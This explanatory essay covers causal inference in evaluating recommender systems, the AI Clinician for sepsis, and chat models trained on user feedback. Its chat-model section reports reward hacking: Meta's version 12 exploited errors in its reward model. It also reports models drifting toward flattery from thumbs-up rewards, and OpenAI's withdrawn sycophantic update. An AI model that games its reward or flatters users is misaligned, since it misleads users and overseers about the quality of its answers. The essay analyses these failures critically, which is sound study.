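In a twelve-day randomised test at an online shop, *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) compared models trained to increase clicks, additions to the basket or orders. The click model got no more clicks than a simple similarity ranking. The order model slightly reduced clicks but raised orders and sales value, and did best commercially. The click model did not necessarily fail because people would have clicked anyway, since the baseline already captured click patterns well. If the sales figures count only orders that came through the recommendations, the order model's gain may include purchases that customers would have made without them.

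Spotify has tested the effect of leaving out unnecessary recommendations. It already withheld recommendations in a small random share of eligible cases. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases to extend Spotify's production model. The new model predicts how likely someone is to stream an item if it is recommended and if it is not.

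The new rule recommends an item only when the chance of a stream after a recommendation is above one cut-off and the chance of a stream without one is below another. The developers couldn't subtract the second chance from the first because the two cover different periods. Spotify counts a stream after a recommendation only if it comes within minutes or hours, but it counts streams without a recommendation over two days. A useful recommendation might therefore show a 20% chance of a stream with it and 25% without it, and appear to do harm.

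In a two-week test on millions of users, adding the second cut-off reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. Spotify therefore freed some space with little or no loss of listening. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were already making a difference, but the test can't establish this, because the 7% depends on where they set the cut-off and a recommendation that someone ignores makes no difference either.

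Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with hundreds of millions of users, tried an uplift model at two stages of its recommender. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) reports that time in the app rose by 0.044% in a 13-day test of one stage and 0.073% in an eight-day test of the other. These gains were measured in the live app, but they are tiny, and more time in the app isn't necessarily good for the people using it.

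Ordinary recommenders can also have large effects. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) modelled viewing at Netflix to estimate what would happen without personalisation, and checked the model against a randomised experiment. Most of the increase in viewing came from matching titles to people, not just from showing them titles. The gains were largest for moderately popular titles, perhaps because viewers would find the biggest hits anyway and few would enjoy the most obscure titles.

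Netflix also uses effect estimates to judge what it recommends. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a row of titles from the homepage and the recommender filled the gap. They use logs in which the system chose some content at random and recorded the probabilities. Across 11 randomised tests in which Netflix removed rows, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured losses. This suggests that good logs can replace some experiments. But 11 tests is a small number, and the 82% is probably a little high if the team used the same tests to choose among several estimators.

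### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Doctors can rarely randomise treatment as freely as a website randomises its homepage. In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if these aren't enough, vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments.

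In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that tries to learn this balance from past patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program was trained on the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis in Boston intensive-care units, from a database covering 2001 to 2012. The program divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, or groups of similar patients. It gets a reward if the patient survives and a penalty if the patient dies, and it learns which doses in each state tend to lead to survival.

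The main claim was that patients died less often when their doses matched the program's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* describes this as lower mortality when prescribers "followed" the suggestions. That wording is misleading, because the doctors in these records never saw the suggestions. They chose doses for their own reasons, and some of those doses happened to match.

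This pattern can arise even if the dose makes no difference. Suppose that, whatever dose they receive, 1,000 moderately ill patients have a 10% risk of death and 1,000 severely ill patients have a 50% risk. Doctors' doses match the program's for 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, because they give severe cases unusual doses. Among the 1,000 patients with matching doses, 180 die (80 moderately ill and 100 severely ill). Among the other 1,000, 420 die (20 moderately ill and 400 severely ill). Matching the program seems to cut mortality from 42% to 18%, but the difference comes entirely from how ill the patients were.

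Adjusting for severity would solve this if the 750 states captured everything the doctors knew. Critics of the AI Clinician and similar programs, including Jeter and colleagues and Gottesman and colleagues, doubted that the records contained all of that information. If doctors give more of a drug to the sicker patients within a state, the drug may look harmful, as statins did when cholesterol was missing from the records.

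Their other main objection was that few patients' full histories match the learned policy. A patient's first three days contain 18 four-hour blocks. If a doctor's dose matches the program's 80% of the time, independently in each block, only 1.8% of patients will match throughout, or about 62 people in a test set of 3,417 patients, a fifth of the Boston records. If doses match half the time, about one patient in 262,000 will match throughout. Inverse-propensity weighting then estimates the policy's value from very few people, even if the records include every confounder.

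In a later paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment of the program. Checking for these hazards can help identify dangerous suggestions, but a program can avoid all four without saving any lives. A separate experiment used 24 patient scenarios to study how the program's suggestions influence prescribing, which also doesn't show what would happen to patients.

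Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described a severe problem in judging such policies. They proposed a reward that includes causes of death and key indicators from treatment guidelines, and a new way to evaluate policies from old records. A richer reward gives the program more frequent feedback, but it doesn't add the missing information about why doctors chose each dose.

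No published trial appears to have tested whether following the AI Clinician's advice reduces deaths, so its survival benefit and the harm its critics feared are both still predictions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most evidence on using AI to tailor fluids is retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, another 2026 review, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. The first review also says that recent trials have not settled whether patients should get more or less fluid early on, so a trial that randomised patients between the two strategies would be easier to justify.

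Sepsis alerts have more prospective evidence behind them, but that evidence has a similar weakness. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the TREWS warning system that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours. The review attributes this difference to acting on the alerts. However, response times were not randomised, and doctors may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

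### Chat models and users' reactions

The most detailed public account of training language models with data from a live product is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the eight versions that followed the public launch by giving it to randomly chosen users for a week. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the product and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much they used it.

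The second figure is harder to interpret because it includes only people who used the product during the test. Suppose 50 of 100 users send ten messages each. With a new model, they send the same number, and ten more people start sending four messages each. Total messages rise from 500 to 540, but the average among active users falls from ten to nine. The average can also rise because casual users leave. Neither figure measures whether the conversations helped people.

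These gains also don't show that users' reactions make a good reward. The main reward came from a model of paid annotators' preferences between pairs of answers. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or react in other ways. It used some of these predictions to choose training examples, but Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

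- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was saying something flattering or wishing them good night.
- They rarely rewarded a useful clarifying question, but reacted to the final answer that it made possible.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had different rates of positive reactions whatever the quality of the answers.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had already seemed before the latest answer.

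The last two are forms of confounding, because a user who was already happy resembles a patient with a mild illness.

The clearest failure in Meta's live tests was version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a randomised test with real users, the amount of use fell by 2.9% and regular use barely changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. The test showed that the rewards had overstated the improvement, but not that confounding was the cause.

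In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much. It later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

Removing a bias from the reward may not keep it out of the model's answers. Meta's team deleted all emojis from answers before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour emojis directly. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Prompts from old conversations also made worse training data. In a randomised test, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more use than one trained on prompts from conversations with earlier versions.

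### Causal corrections for preference data

Most causal work on language models so far concerns people's choices between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the treatment as the prompt together with the two answers, and the outcome as the user's choice. A reward model trained on these choices can predict what people would prefer in new cases if the usual conditions for causal inference hold, including no unmeasured confounding and positivity.

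The first condition often fails when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts may ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts prefer a technical answer 80% of the time, other people prefer one 30% of the time, and experts write 90% of the specialised questions. Technical answers will then win 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of comparisons on these questions. A model that isn't told who is asking will learn to give technical answers to patients too, though most of them would prefer simpler ones. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would remove the link between the question and the rater, but the model would still need information about who is asking to give each person a suitable answer.

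Positivity is also hard to achieve, because no dataset contains more than a tiny share of possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest describing answers by a few underlying features, such as topic and tone, and requiring only that every combination of features appears in the data. Some combinations can still be missing. If all the answers about work are formal, for example, the data can't be used to tell whether people would like informal ones.

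Their framework also implies that preference data can show only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding any amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparing scores across prompts is unreliable. Meta had this problem when it tried to find difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations generally got lower scores, and the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team switched to choosing prompts whose answers had widely varying scores, which requires comparing only answers to the same prompt.

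Other researchers have adapted double robustness to preferences. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) extends it from estimating effects to training language models. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a method that works if its model of either people's preferences or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy serves as the propensity because it describes how likely each answer was. They report better and more reliable results than existing training methods. But as with the DR-learner, double robustness doesn't help when a confounder, such as raters' expertise, is missing from the data.

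There is much less evidence about learning from what happens to users later. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on users' conversation histories and their replies to answers, and reported clear improvements over strong baselines. It used a fixed set of logs and left training a deployed model on its own new conversations to future work. A user's next message can show that an answer was confusing or incomplete, but it usually arrives before anyone knows whether the advice worked. Even Meta's randomised tests followed people for only a week and measured how much they used the product. To learn whether a model's medical or financial advice helps, a developer would have to vary the advice at random and follow people long enough to see the results.
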